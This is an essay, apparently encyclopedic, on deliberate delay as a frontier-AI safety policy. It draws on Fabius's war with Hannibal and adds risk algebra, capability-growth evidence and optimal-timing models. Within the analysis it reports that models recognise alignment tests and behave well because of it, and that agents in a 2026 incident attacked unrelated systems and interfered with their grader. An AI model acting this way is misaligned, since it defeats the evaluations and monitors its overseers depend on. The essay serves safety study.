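# Delay as a deliberate safety policy for frontier AI

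## What deliberate delay means, from Fabius to frontier AI

Deliberate delay is a safety policy in which an AI developer or regulator postpones an irreversible step because it expects the step to be safer later. The policy mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because they have new abilities and can fail in new ways. Deliberate delay differs from slowness or indecision in that the developer has a reason to think waiting will help and a plan for using the time. Several AI companies said in 2026 that they were delaying in this way.

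In what military writers call a Fabian strategy, a commander avoids a decisive battle and wears the enemy down instead. The name comes from Quintus Fabius Maximus, the Roman general who fought Hannibal of Carthage that way in 217 BC. The strategy assumes that the side avoiding a decisive encounter grows stronger over time, relative to the danger it faces. If this assumption, the Fabian premise, is false, delay makes the eventual encounter worse. The Roman case is useful because Rome tried both delay and battle against Hannibal within about a year, and because delay alone did not win the war.

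### Fabius against Hannibal

Hannibal crossed the Alps into Italy in 218 BC, at the start of the Second Punic War between Rome and Carthage, and beat a Roman army at the river Trebia. The next year he caught another in fog, on a narrow road between the hills and Lake Trasimene, and destroyed it in about three hours. *Livy's History of Rome* (1905), an English translation of an account written some two centuries after the war, puts the Roman dead at 15,000 and Hannibal's at 2,500. Gaius Flaminius, one of the two consuls who commanded Rome's armies that year, died in the battle after refusing his officers' advice to wait for his colleague's army. In the panic that followed, the Roman assembly gave Fabius the powers of a dictator, an emergency office with a six-month term, and made Marcus Minucius Rufus his deputy.

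Fabius decided not to fight a pitched battle. According to Livy, he kept his army on high ground, close enough to keep Hannibal in sight but too far away for Hannibal to force an engagement. Plutarch explains in his *Life of Fabius Maximus* that the hills kept the Romans out of reach of Hannibal's cavalry. Roman soldiers left camp for wood and fodder only in large groups and within fixed limits. But Hannibal's men lived off the land and had to scatter to find food, and Fabius kept horsemen and light infantry ready to attack them when they did. He also ordered farmers in Hannibal's path to burn their houses and destroy their crops before they fled.

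The Romans fought constantly during this delay, but in what Livy calls "slight encounters, fought on safe ground with a retreat close at hand". In each one, Hannibal lost a few men he could not easily replace, and Roman troops who had known only defeat regained some confidence.

Livy gives the fullest statement of why time favoured Rome in a speech he attributes to Fabius in 216 BC. Ancient historians composed such speeches freely, so it is better evidence of how Romans came to understand the policy than of anything Fabius said. In the speech, Fabius argues that Rome was fighting at home, where citizens and allies supplied men, horses and food, and that its soldiers were learning. Hannibal, he says, was far from home with no reinforcements or money coming in, hardly a third of his original army left, and no Italian town willing to open its gates. Admirers of Fabius tend to omit the speech's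 condition that the argument holds "as long as the conditions remain the same".

Modern accounts broadly agree with the diagnosis. *The Limits of Brilliance*, an article on Hannibal's supply problems, credits Rome's advantage in manpower and logistics, and traces Hannibal's failure to his inability to win over enough Italian communities or secure a lasting source of supplies. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, May 15, 2026*, a blog post by the historian Bret Devereaux, explains how geography added to the problem. Walled towns loyal to Rome dotted the country around the city and held the grain. To get it, Hannibal would have had to besiege the towns one by one, pinning down an army whose successes depended on movement. If he marched past them, their garrisons could pick off his foragers.

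The policy did a lot of harm, though, mostly to people who had not chosen it. In the summer of 217 BC Hannibal burned his way across the Falernian plain in Campania, some of the best farmland in Italy, while the Roman army watched from the hills. In Plutarch's version, Minucius remarked that Fabius was always arranging beautiful theatres from which to see Italy laid waste. Fabius then trapped Hannibal in the plain by holding the pass he needed to leave by. Hannibal had his men tie burning wood to the horns of about 2,000 oxen and drive them up the slopes at night. The guards mistook the lights for an army and left the pass, and Hannibal marched out through it. Fabius had been planning to attack in the morning, but he suspected an ambush and kept his men in camp until daybreak. His habit of never risking a general battle served him badly that night, when he had the enemy trapped.

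Fabius next lost public support. Hannibal spared Fabius's estates while burning everything around them, so that Romans would suspect a secret bargain. Then Minucius, in command while Fabius was away in Rome, disobeyed orders and won a skirmish near the town of Gereonium. Livy reports one account in which 6,000 of the enemy and 5,000 Romans died, but the news reached Rome as a splendid victory. A tribune named Metilius accused Fabius of dragging out the war to prolong his own power as dictator, and the assembly voted Minucius equal authority. The two men split the legions between them. Hannibal promptly hid some 5,000 men in the hollows around a hill and lured Minucius into attacking a small force there, and Fabius had to march out and rescue him. Minucius gave his command back the same day. The policy of delay survived because its loudest critic failed quickly, and while Fabius was close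 enough to rescue him.

### Cannae

The consuls who took over from Fabius kept to his method through the winter. By the summer of 216 BC Rome had two new consuls, Gaius Terentius Varro and Lucius Aemilius Paulus, who commanded on alternate days. Varro had promised to finish the war on the day he first saw the enemy, while Paulus favoured caution.

Rome had a serious reason to fight, although ancient writers blame what followed on Varro's rashness. Hannibal had seized a grain store at Cannae, in the south-east, and the commanders in the field wrote to the Senate that he was stripping the country and that they could no longer be sure of the allies. Time had favoured Rome in large part because its allies were loyal. Delay left their farms to burn and slowly wore away that loyalty, so the Senate chose battle.

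Rome fielded its largest army yet, 87,200 men by the highest figure Livy found, against about 50,000 under Hannibal. On a day when Varro held command, the Romans crossed the river Aufidus and attacked. Hannibal's centre fell back and the Roman infantry crowded after it. His African troops then closed in from both sides, and his cavalry struck from behind.

The number of dead is uncertain. Livy gives 45,500 infantry and 2,700 cavalry, which would mean that more than half the army died in a day. Plutarch gives a round 50,000. Polybius, a Greek historian who wrote more than a century before Livy, gives 70,000, according to Dickinson College Commentaries' *Nepos, Life of Hannibal*. Some modern historians, including Adrian Goldsworthy, have doubted Polybius's figure, according to The History Herald's *Hannibal and the Punic Wars*. In an exchange with Goldsworthy, Yozan Dirk Mosig defended it,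 arguing that Polybius is the more reliable writer overall. A few scholars have argued for far lower losses, one of them for 16,000 at most.

Cannae is good evidence that fighting Hannibal on open ground, on his terms, was a disaster, but weaker evidence that waiting would have beaten him. Livy says that Hannibal had barely ten days' grain left before the battle and that his Spanish troops were ready to desert. But Livy drew on the historian Fabius Pictor, whom Plutarch describes as a kinsman of the general Fabius, and Livy himself complains that the family's descendants exaggerated the general's record. The people who shaped this account had strong reason to make it look as if waiting had been weeks from success.

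### How the war ended

After the battle, Capua and Tarentum, two of the most important cities in southern Italy, went over to Hannibal. Rome returned to avoiding him in the open field. According to ACOUP, one Roman army usually shadowed Hannibal while another besieged the towns that had revolted. He could be in only one place at a time, and he steadily lost ground. Fabius himself retook Tarentum in 209 BC. So delay worked when Rome used it against one opponent in one theatre and kept up steady pressure everywhere else.

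Even that did not settle the war, and two later events limit the lesson of Fabius's example. In 207 BC Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal brought a second army over the Alps to join him. The Romans intercepted and destroyed it at the river Metaurus, in the campaign that closes Book 27 of Livy's *The History of Rome*. Half of Fabius's argument had been that Hannibal lacked reinforcements, and he would have had them if the brothers had met. Rome had to seek out and win a decisive battle for delay to keep working in its favour.

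The other event was the invasion of Africa. Publius Cornelius Scipio, consul in 205 BC, wanted to attack Carthage itself, and Fabius fought the plan hard. Plutarch reports that he blocked public money for it and frightened the Romans into limiting Scipio to the troops already in Sicily and 300 of his veterans from Spain. When Scipio won victories in Africa anyway, Fabius demanded that Rome replace him. Carthage recalled Hannibal from Italy in 203 BC. Fabius died at about the time Hannibal sailed, and Scipio defeated Hannibal in 202 BC. Plutarch thinks Fabius opposed the plan at first out of honest caution and later out of rivalry, which seems a fair reading. Either way, Fabius kept giving the advice that had been right in 217 BC after the conditions behind it had changed.

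### From the Roman war to frontier AI

For an AI developer, the counterpart of the pitched battle is a decisive deployment, which means using a system in a way whose consequences cannot be undone if the system proves unsafe. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is one example, since nobody can recall every copy. Giving a system control of critical infrastructure could be another. Many other deployments are closer to Fabius's small fights on safe ground, such as a trial with a few users that the developer can end in an afternoon. A developer can learn a good deal from such trials while refusing decisive deployments.

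The developer hopes that waiting will bring mostly knowledge and institutions. These include better methods for alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee or cannot watch. They also include better tests for dangerous behaviour, public bodies with the staff and authority to inspect models, and laws that give those bodies force. These would serve the purpose that recruits, grain and allies served for Rome. Delay alone produces none of them. Fabius trained his troops and attacked foragers during the months he gained, and a developer would likewise need to do the corresponding work while a release is postponed.

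Delaying AI also has some of the same drawbacks as Fabius's strategy. People who would have benefited from a system go without it, and they had no more say in the delay than the farmers of Campania had. A company that calls for delay while it is ahead of its competitors can expect to be accused, as Metilius accused Fabius, of wanting to hold on to its position. Even if the accusation is false, as it probably was in Fabius's case, it could end the policy.

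Hannibal's army had to eat, so delay weakened it while Rome's defence grew stronger. An unsafe model left alone on a server stays as dangerous as it was, so any gain from waiting has to come from the defender's side. If the developer keeps training more capable models in the meantime, the danger grows too, and the Fabian premise holds only if safety work grows faster. Fabius could also estimate how the war was going by watching the enemy's foragers, but AI developers have no equally clear way to judge their progress.

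It is also harder than it looks to tell whether a developer has delayed. Public deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, as a product or download. Internal deployment means using it inside the company, for example to write software or run experiments. Holding back a public release is often cautious, but the developer can still use the model internally to build more capable models, which can then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. A model that never reaches a customer could therefore shape its successors and pass on its flaws. In that case, internal deployment may be the decisive step, and a company that announces a delayed release while using the model for its own AI research has delayed less than it appears to have.

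The largest difference from the Roman case is the number of opponents. Fabius faced one army, which hunger weakened while he waited. A developer, regulator or coalition considering delay in AI faces two opponents, the unsafe system it might deploy and a rival developer or state that could reach or deploy the same capability first. Waiting can help against the system because research continues, but it hurts against the rival, which is catching up and may care less about safety.

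The two effects can work against each other. Suppose, for illustration, that deploying a system today carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a year of safety work would cut this to 4 per cent. With no rival, waiting is safer. Now suppose there is a rival whose system carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that only the first system deployed affects the outcome. If the rival has a one-in-five chance of deploying during that year, waiting gives an overall risk of 7.2 per cent, still below the 10 per cent from deploying now. If the rival's chance is one in two, the overall risk rises to 12 per cent, so waiting is more dangerous than deploying now, even if the safety work goes as planned.

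The two opponents also require different kinds of checking, though both are called verification. Safety verification means establishing, by tests and analysis, that a particular AI system is safe enough to deploy. This is a technical problem, and the developer has the model it needs to examine. Compliance verification means checking that another party is keeping to an agreed limit, such as a ceiling on the size of its training runs. The evidence for that is in the other party's data centre, so a laboratory that is very good at safety verification may still be unable to tell whether its rival has stopped.

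## Checking whether time favours the cautious side

The Fabian premise that time favours the cautious side holds for AI only if safety progress is faster than the growth of danger from the most capable system anywhere. Safety progress lowers the chance that a given deployment ends in catastrophe, while growing capability raises it, because a more capable system can do more damage when it fails and is harder for people to supervise. The most capable system may belong to a rival, or it may be the cautious developer's own unreleased model, already being used to develop its successor.

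Some simple algebra makes the comparison exact. Let $p$ be the chance that deploying the most capable system of the day ends in catastrophe. Let $g$ be the yearly rate at which growing capability pushes $p$ up, and $s$ the yearly rate at which safety progress pulls it down. If $p$ is small and both rates stay steady, then after $t$ years

$$p(t) = p(0)\,e^{(g-s)t}$$

and the risk falls only when $s$ is larger than $g$. Suppose the risk today is 10 per cent, with $g$ at 0.4 and $s$ at 0.7. Capability growth alone would then raise the risk by about half each year, and safety work alone would roughly halve it. Together they bring it down to about 7.4 per cent after a year. Now suppose capability starts growing twice as fast, so that $g$ is 0.8, while safety work carries on as before. After a year the risk is about 11 per cent, and waiting has made things worse although the safety team did everything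 it planned to do.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure $g$ or $s$ directly. The formula still helps distinguish two policies that are both called delay. A developer that postpones a release but keeps training leaves $g$ unchanged. A developer that slows its training lowers its own contribution to $g$, and if its rivals slow down too, $g$ itself falls. Faster capability growth is therefore a problem for a developer that only postpones a release, and a reason to slow development.

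### What changes during a delay

The danger depends on several things that change during a delay. The table lists the main ones, with a way to measure each and the measure's main weakness.

| What changes | Effect of waiting | A way to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Better | Rate of deceptive or harmful behaviour in the same tests, model after model | Models may recognise the tests |
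| Safety verification | Better | Share of deliberately planted flaws that auditors find in a new model | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Defences | Better | Time from discovering a software weakness to repairing it | Depends on thousands of outside organisations |
| Legal powers | Better | Whether a named authority can inspect a model and block its use, and how many qualified staff it has | An authority may never use its powers |
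| Rival capability | Worse | Time between the leader and a rival reaching the same test score | Misses models that rivals keep private |
| Algorithmic progress | Worse | Computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability | Estimates differ several-fold |
| Hardware cost | Worse | Price of a fixed amount of computation | Shortages and export controls distort prices |
| Theft risk | Worse | How often hired attackers succeed in taking model weights in a test | Says little about the best state attackers |

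Software defence, for example, does not improve through waiting alone. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the first weeks of Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the company's Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. They found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them. An extra month before attackers get a similar model helps only if people use it to fix flaws.

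The losses come whether or not the cautious side does anything. Algorithmic progress means that the same computing power trains a better model each year, so capabilities that only the leader could afford come within reach of others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Some of the estimates could shift nearly tenfold under different statistical assumptions. If a training run costs $100 million today and hardware prices do not change, the same capability would cost about $11 million after a two-year delay if the requirement falls threefold a year. It would cost $1 million if the requirement falls tenfold a year.

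The risk of theft builds up over time even if security stays the same. It is best expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a month, the chance that someone steals the model's weights during a two-year delay is about 21 per cent. A developer that keeps a dangerous model in storage needs to weigh that risk against the benefits of waiting.

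### How fast capability is growing

The most striking recent figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

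In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, then fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The figures cover 13 models scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

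This does not show that $g$ rose sevenfold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement in those years came from later stages of training, which loss does not capture. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

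The bend may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, much of the steep stretch is catching up, and the curve should flatten out. Two broader capability indexes do not show the same bend. METR has since suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

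A better guide to $g$ is a study METR carried out inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

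Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that those estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and drop to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Outsiders cannot determine which estimate is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed it because it could help other developers go faster.

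A decision about delay depends heavily on whether this was a single step up or the start of a self-reinforcing speed-up. After a single step, $g$ is higher but steady. If better models keep making research faster, $g$ keeps rising, and a delay that was safe to begin in spring may not be safe by autumn.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that its author has kept adding to, makes the case for a single step. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Neither company has doubled its speed twice, so Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain a year later. Data from a research institute support the earlier date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of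 many tests began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The speed-up was not universal, either. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration at all, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

This is a serious challenge to METR's 80 per cent, and METR accepts part of it, since it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and it found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. Planning a delay on the assumption that $g$ has stopped rising would be reckless.

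Anthropic's figures on who does its research support the same conclusion. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself carries out. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company made its estimate. Staff grouped about 15,000 research tasks drawn from internal records. Anthropic's model Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. Claude led about 26 per cent of the measured work by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

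The share of tasks that Claude leads has risen very steeply, but it doesn't measure how fast research is going. If Claude leads a quarter of the work and people still limit the pace of the rest, research as a whole may go only a little faster. The figure is most useful as an early warning, because it shows how much of the process would speed up again with the next model.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described a similar effect at his laboratory when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in its stronger position and quicker releases (reported in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). But a company can release models more often without improving them more each year, so quicker releases alone do not show that capability is growing faster.

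Capability, then, is growing about twice as fast as before at one leading developer, while the evidence of acceleration elsewhere is less clear. It is harder to say how much danger this adds. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven before. That is an eightfold increase in a year instead of a little over threefold, but a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Risk can also be low while rising quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

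### The missing measure of safety progress

In 2025 and 2026, no developer or evaluator seems to have published a comparable series of figures for safety, showing how quickly research is lowering the chance that a frontier system causes a catastrophe. Many studies examine particular methods or models, but they use different tests, so nobody can combine their results into a trend.

Some of Anthropic's September measurements come close to measuring safety progress. They cover how well the company oversees its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. As IT之家 reports, one monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system picked out around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them went to human reviewers. These figures measure how much checking goes on. They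 don't clearly measure safety progress, because a falling rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave better or that the monitor misses more.

Anthropic also published the share of its computing power that goes to safety research, but cautioned that this understates the effort because safety work often needs less computing power than training does. The share also doesn't measure what the research achieves. METR had planned to check the split between safety and capability work as part of its study, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, according to Bot Mutiny.

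The tests are also becoming less reliable. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that knows it is in an alignment test may behave well for that reason alone, so scores could improve from one model to the next while real behaviour stayed the same or got worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The usual problem with capability tests is that models outgrow them, which makes progress look slower than it is. Errors in alignment tests are more dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is.

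The lack of a safety measure is already a practical problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's idea that developers adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Such a rule would put the comparison of $s$ and $g$ into practice. Pretraining loss could serve as the measure of capability, though Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. There is no agreed measure for the milestones in understanding and monitoring.

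A regular blind audit could provide one measure. An independent team would plant hidden flaws in copies of each new frontier model, and auditors would try to find them without knowing what to look for. If the auditors found 60 per cent of the flaws in this year's models and 75 per cent in next year's, safety verification would be gaining on capability. If the share fell to 45 per cent, it would be falling behind. Because every round would use the newest models, the trend would show which rate is higher without separate measurements of $g$ and $s$. The audit would cover only one kind of safety work, and auditors who are good at finding planted flaws may still miss natural ones. Even so, it would be a better guide to whether a developer should wait than any figure now available.

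### Whether safety research needs frontier models

So far the comparison has treated safety progress and capability growth as independent, but the most serious objection to slowing down is that they are linked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this objection, and argue against it, in *Against racing to AGI*. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. According to the objection, if progress in alignment comes mainly from progress in frontier AI, then slowing frontier AI also slows alignment, and delay gains little.

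Progress in alignment research may depend on having more powerful AI systems, for two reasons. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. Powerful systems can also do alignment research themselves, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made plans that rely on AI for some of the work of aligning or overseeing later AI.

An experiment at Anthropic in 2026 supports both reasons. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per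 cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed the experiments. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and this difficulty is why researchers want frontier systems to study.

The force of the objection depends on how strongly safety progress is linked to capability growth. Suppose that safety progress has one part, $a$, that would happen anyway, and another that rises with capability growth, so that $s = a + bg$. The risk then falls at the rate $a - (1-b)g$. Slowing down reduces the risk if $b$ is below 1, because capability growth then adds more danger than safety, and raises it if $b$ is above 1. In the earlier example, $g$ was 0.4 and $s$ was 0.7, which fits $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. With those values, a year without capability growth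 cuts the risk from 10 per cent to about 6.1, compared with 7.4 at the original pace and 9 at double the pace. With $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 1.25, the order reverses, and a year without capability growth leaves the risk at about 8.2 per cent, while doubling the pace brings it down to 6.7.

Nobody has measured $b$, but there is some reason to think it is below 1. AI helps most with tasks that have a clear score, and capability research has many such tasks. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview sped up the code that trains a small model by an average of about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Much of alignment has no such score, because the hard part is telling whether a system that behaves well will keep doing so when nobody is checking. If that is right, the same AI assistance will tend to speed up capability work more than safety work, unless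 developers direct it towards safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own answer is that racing would make safety research less likely to be effective. They assume, as many others have argued, that a developer in a race will give up some safety for speed, because rapid development leaves less room for care. So even if a race gives researchers stronger models to study, they may not have time to study them.

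Another reply is that the objection explains why safety researchers need a frontier model, but not why they need the next one so soon. Once a capable model exists, they can keep studying and using it while developers slow or stop training its successor. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists among the arguments against slowing down the view that safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, so the best strategy might be to get as close as possible and then stop. Anyone who holds that view accepts delay and disagrees only about when it should begin. Stopping is the difficult part, because a developer has to recognise that it is close and hold back when its models are most valuable. The objection is still right about some of the work, since researchers can't study problems that appear only in more capable systems until those systems exist.

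### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now calls for pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. He did not think this was sensible in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on training the largest models.

Amodei argues that researchers could have done little with a pause in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show those behaviours, so researchers can learn from them how such failures arise and how to prevent them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models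 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Two developments changed his mind. He writes that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. METR's later study supports his claim that progress has sped up, though it dates Anthropic's speed-up from October 2025 and puts it at about twofold.

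The other development was an incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A large group of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to interfere with the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same failings could cause a catastrophe, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He adds that similar but less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

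In terms of the formula, Amodei says both rates have risen since 2023. Faster capability growth makes it more dangerous to carry on as before, and a month of delay is worth more because safety research can now achieve more in that time. This is a good argument for slowing down rather than merely postponing releases, and it fits the evidence that capable models are useful to safety researchers. It also gives the incident its proper weight, since one episode is little evidence of how often such failures happen but does show that a frontier developer's agents can fail in this way as a group, outside the task they were given.

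The argument is less convincing about 2023, because although alignment research may have needed better models, laws, inspectors and independent evaluators did not. Amodei says that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing, and this was also true in 2023. Governments might have wasted a pause that year, but that risk exists now too.

His claim about the present also rests on a judgement that nobody can check. He gives reasons to think alignment research will go well with more time, but he doesn't estimate how quickly it is reducing risk, and no such estimate seems to exist. The plan depends on rivals slowing down too. If one company slows alone, a rival will soon have the most capable system, and $g$ will hardly change.

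### A checklist

The questions below classify a proposed delay as favourable, unfavourable or unknown. The audit question matters most because it compares the two rates directly. A delay is favourable if the audit trend is favourable and no other answer is unfavourable. It is unfavourable if the audit trend is unfavourable and capability growth will not slow. In all other cases it is unknown, which is a reason to start measuring, not to deploy. Most developers in late 2026 would have to answer "unknown", since none seems to publish the audit trend.

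| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are auditors finding a larger share of planted flaws in each new frontier model? | The share is rising | The share is falling | Nobody runs the test, or models can recognise it |
| Will capability growth slow during the delay, at the developer and at its rivals? | Yes, and outsiders can confirm it | No, training continues as before | Companies have promised it but nobody can check |
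| Can safety researchers study and use a current frontier model throughout? | Yes, with enough computing power | No, or the problem appears only in later models | The developer has not settled access or budget |
| Will defences and legal powers improve before the delay ends? | Yes, with staff and dates in place | No one is working on them | There are plans but no staff or dates |
| Could theft or cheaper training put the same capability in less careful hands first? | Unlikely on current estimates | Likely on current estimates | Nobody has made an estimate |

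## Working out how long to wait when no rival can act first

Waiting has drawbacks even for a developer with no rival. People die whom the system might have saved, and a war or an engineered pandemic may come before the system can help prevent it. If safety work is lowering the risk of deployment, the developer has to decide when the expected harm from another month's delay outweighs the reduction in risk.

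### The basic rule

Suppose one decision-maker will make a single decisive deployment, or launch. Let $m$ be the background hazard rate, which here is the yearly chance that a person alive today dies of something unrelated to the launch. Let $P(t)$ be the chance that a launch after $t$ years ends in catastrophe. That person benefits only if she is still alive at the launch and the launch succeeds, and the chance of both is

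$$e^{-mt}\,(1-P(t))$$

The best delay is the $t$ that maximizes this. Suppose the risk falls at a steady proportional rate $k$, so that $P(t) = P(0)\,e^{-kt}$. Here $k$ is the net rate $s - g$ from the earlier comparison of safety progress with capability growth, so it is positive only if the Fabian premise holds.

Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk at a rate of $kP$. It also exposes the person to the background hazard, which costs her $m$ times the chance of success she would otherwise have had, or $m(1-P)$. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal, at a risk of

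$$P^* = \frac{m}{m+k}$$

If the risk is already below $P^*$, the decision-maker should launch at once. Otherwise the wait is $\ln(P(0)/P^*)/k$ years.

The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50 per cent and a background hazard of 0.025 a year, which corresponds to about 40 more years of life.

| Rate $k$ at which risk falls | Risk at which to launch | Wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
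|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% (already below it) | None | 50% |
| 0.083 | 23% | 9.3 years | 61% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

The wait is longest when safety work reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. When $k$ is 2, the work removes most of the risk within a year or two, so little is gained by waiting longer. When $k$ is 0.01, a year's work lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point, while deaths from other causes that year amount to more than a percentage point. At rates in between, a year's work can lower the risk enough to justify the delay and still leave enough risk to justify waiting longer. With these numbers, the wait peaks at a little over nine years, when the risk is falling by about 8 per cent a year.

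The immediate launch at 0.01 is hard to accept, since it means taking a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe because safety research is going badly. The arithmetic is right, but the formula treats $k$ as fixed. A developer in that position should hire more safety researchers or try a different design before launching.

The rule also leaves out the value of life before launch. It treats someone who lives nine more good years and then dies in a failed launch the same as someone who dies today. Including those years makes the best wait slightly longer.

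Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes an earlier model of this kind, which Binder published in 2021. Binder also weighs the danger of staying in a vulnerable state against the one-off danger of leaving it, and gets the same condition for the best time to leave. But his hazard is human extinction, which is much less likely in any year than the death of a given person, so the best wait is much longer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and $k$ is 0.1, a hazard of 0.025 means launching after about nine years, at a risk of 20 per cent. A hazard of 0.001 means waiting about 39 years, until the risk is down to 1 per cent.

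In Binder's model, better safety techniques can increase the danger. Suppose a government estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that would destroy it. With $k$ at 0.1, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9 per cent. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 12 per cent to 8, the government launches, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent.

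### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. The risk of launching one should therefore be weighed against the deaths that will happen without it.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, where $x$ is the chance of failure, so the break-even risk is about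 97 per cent.

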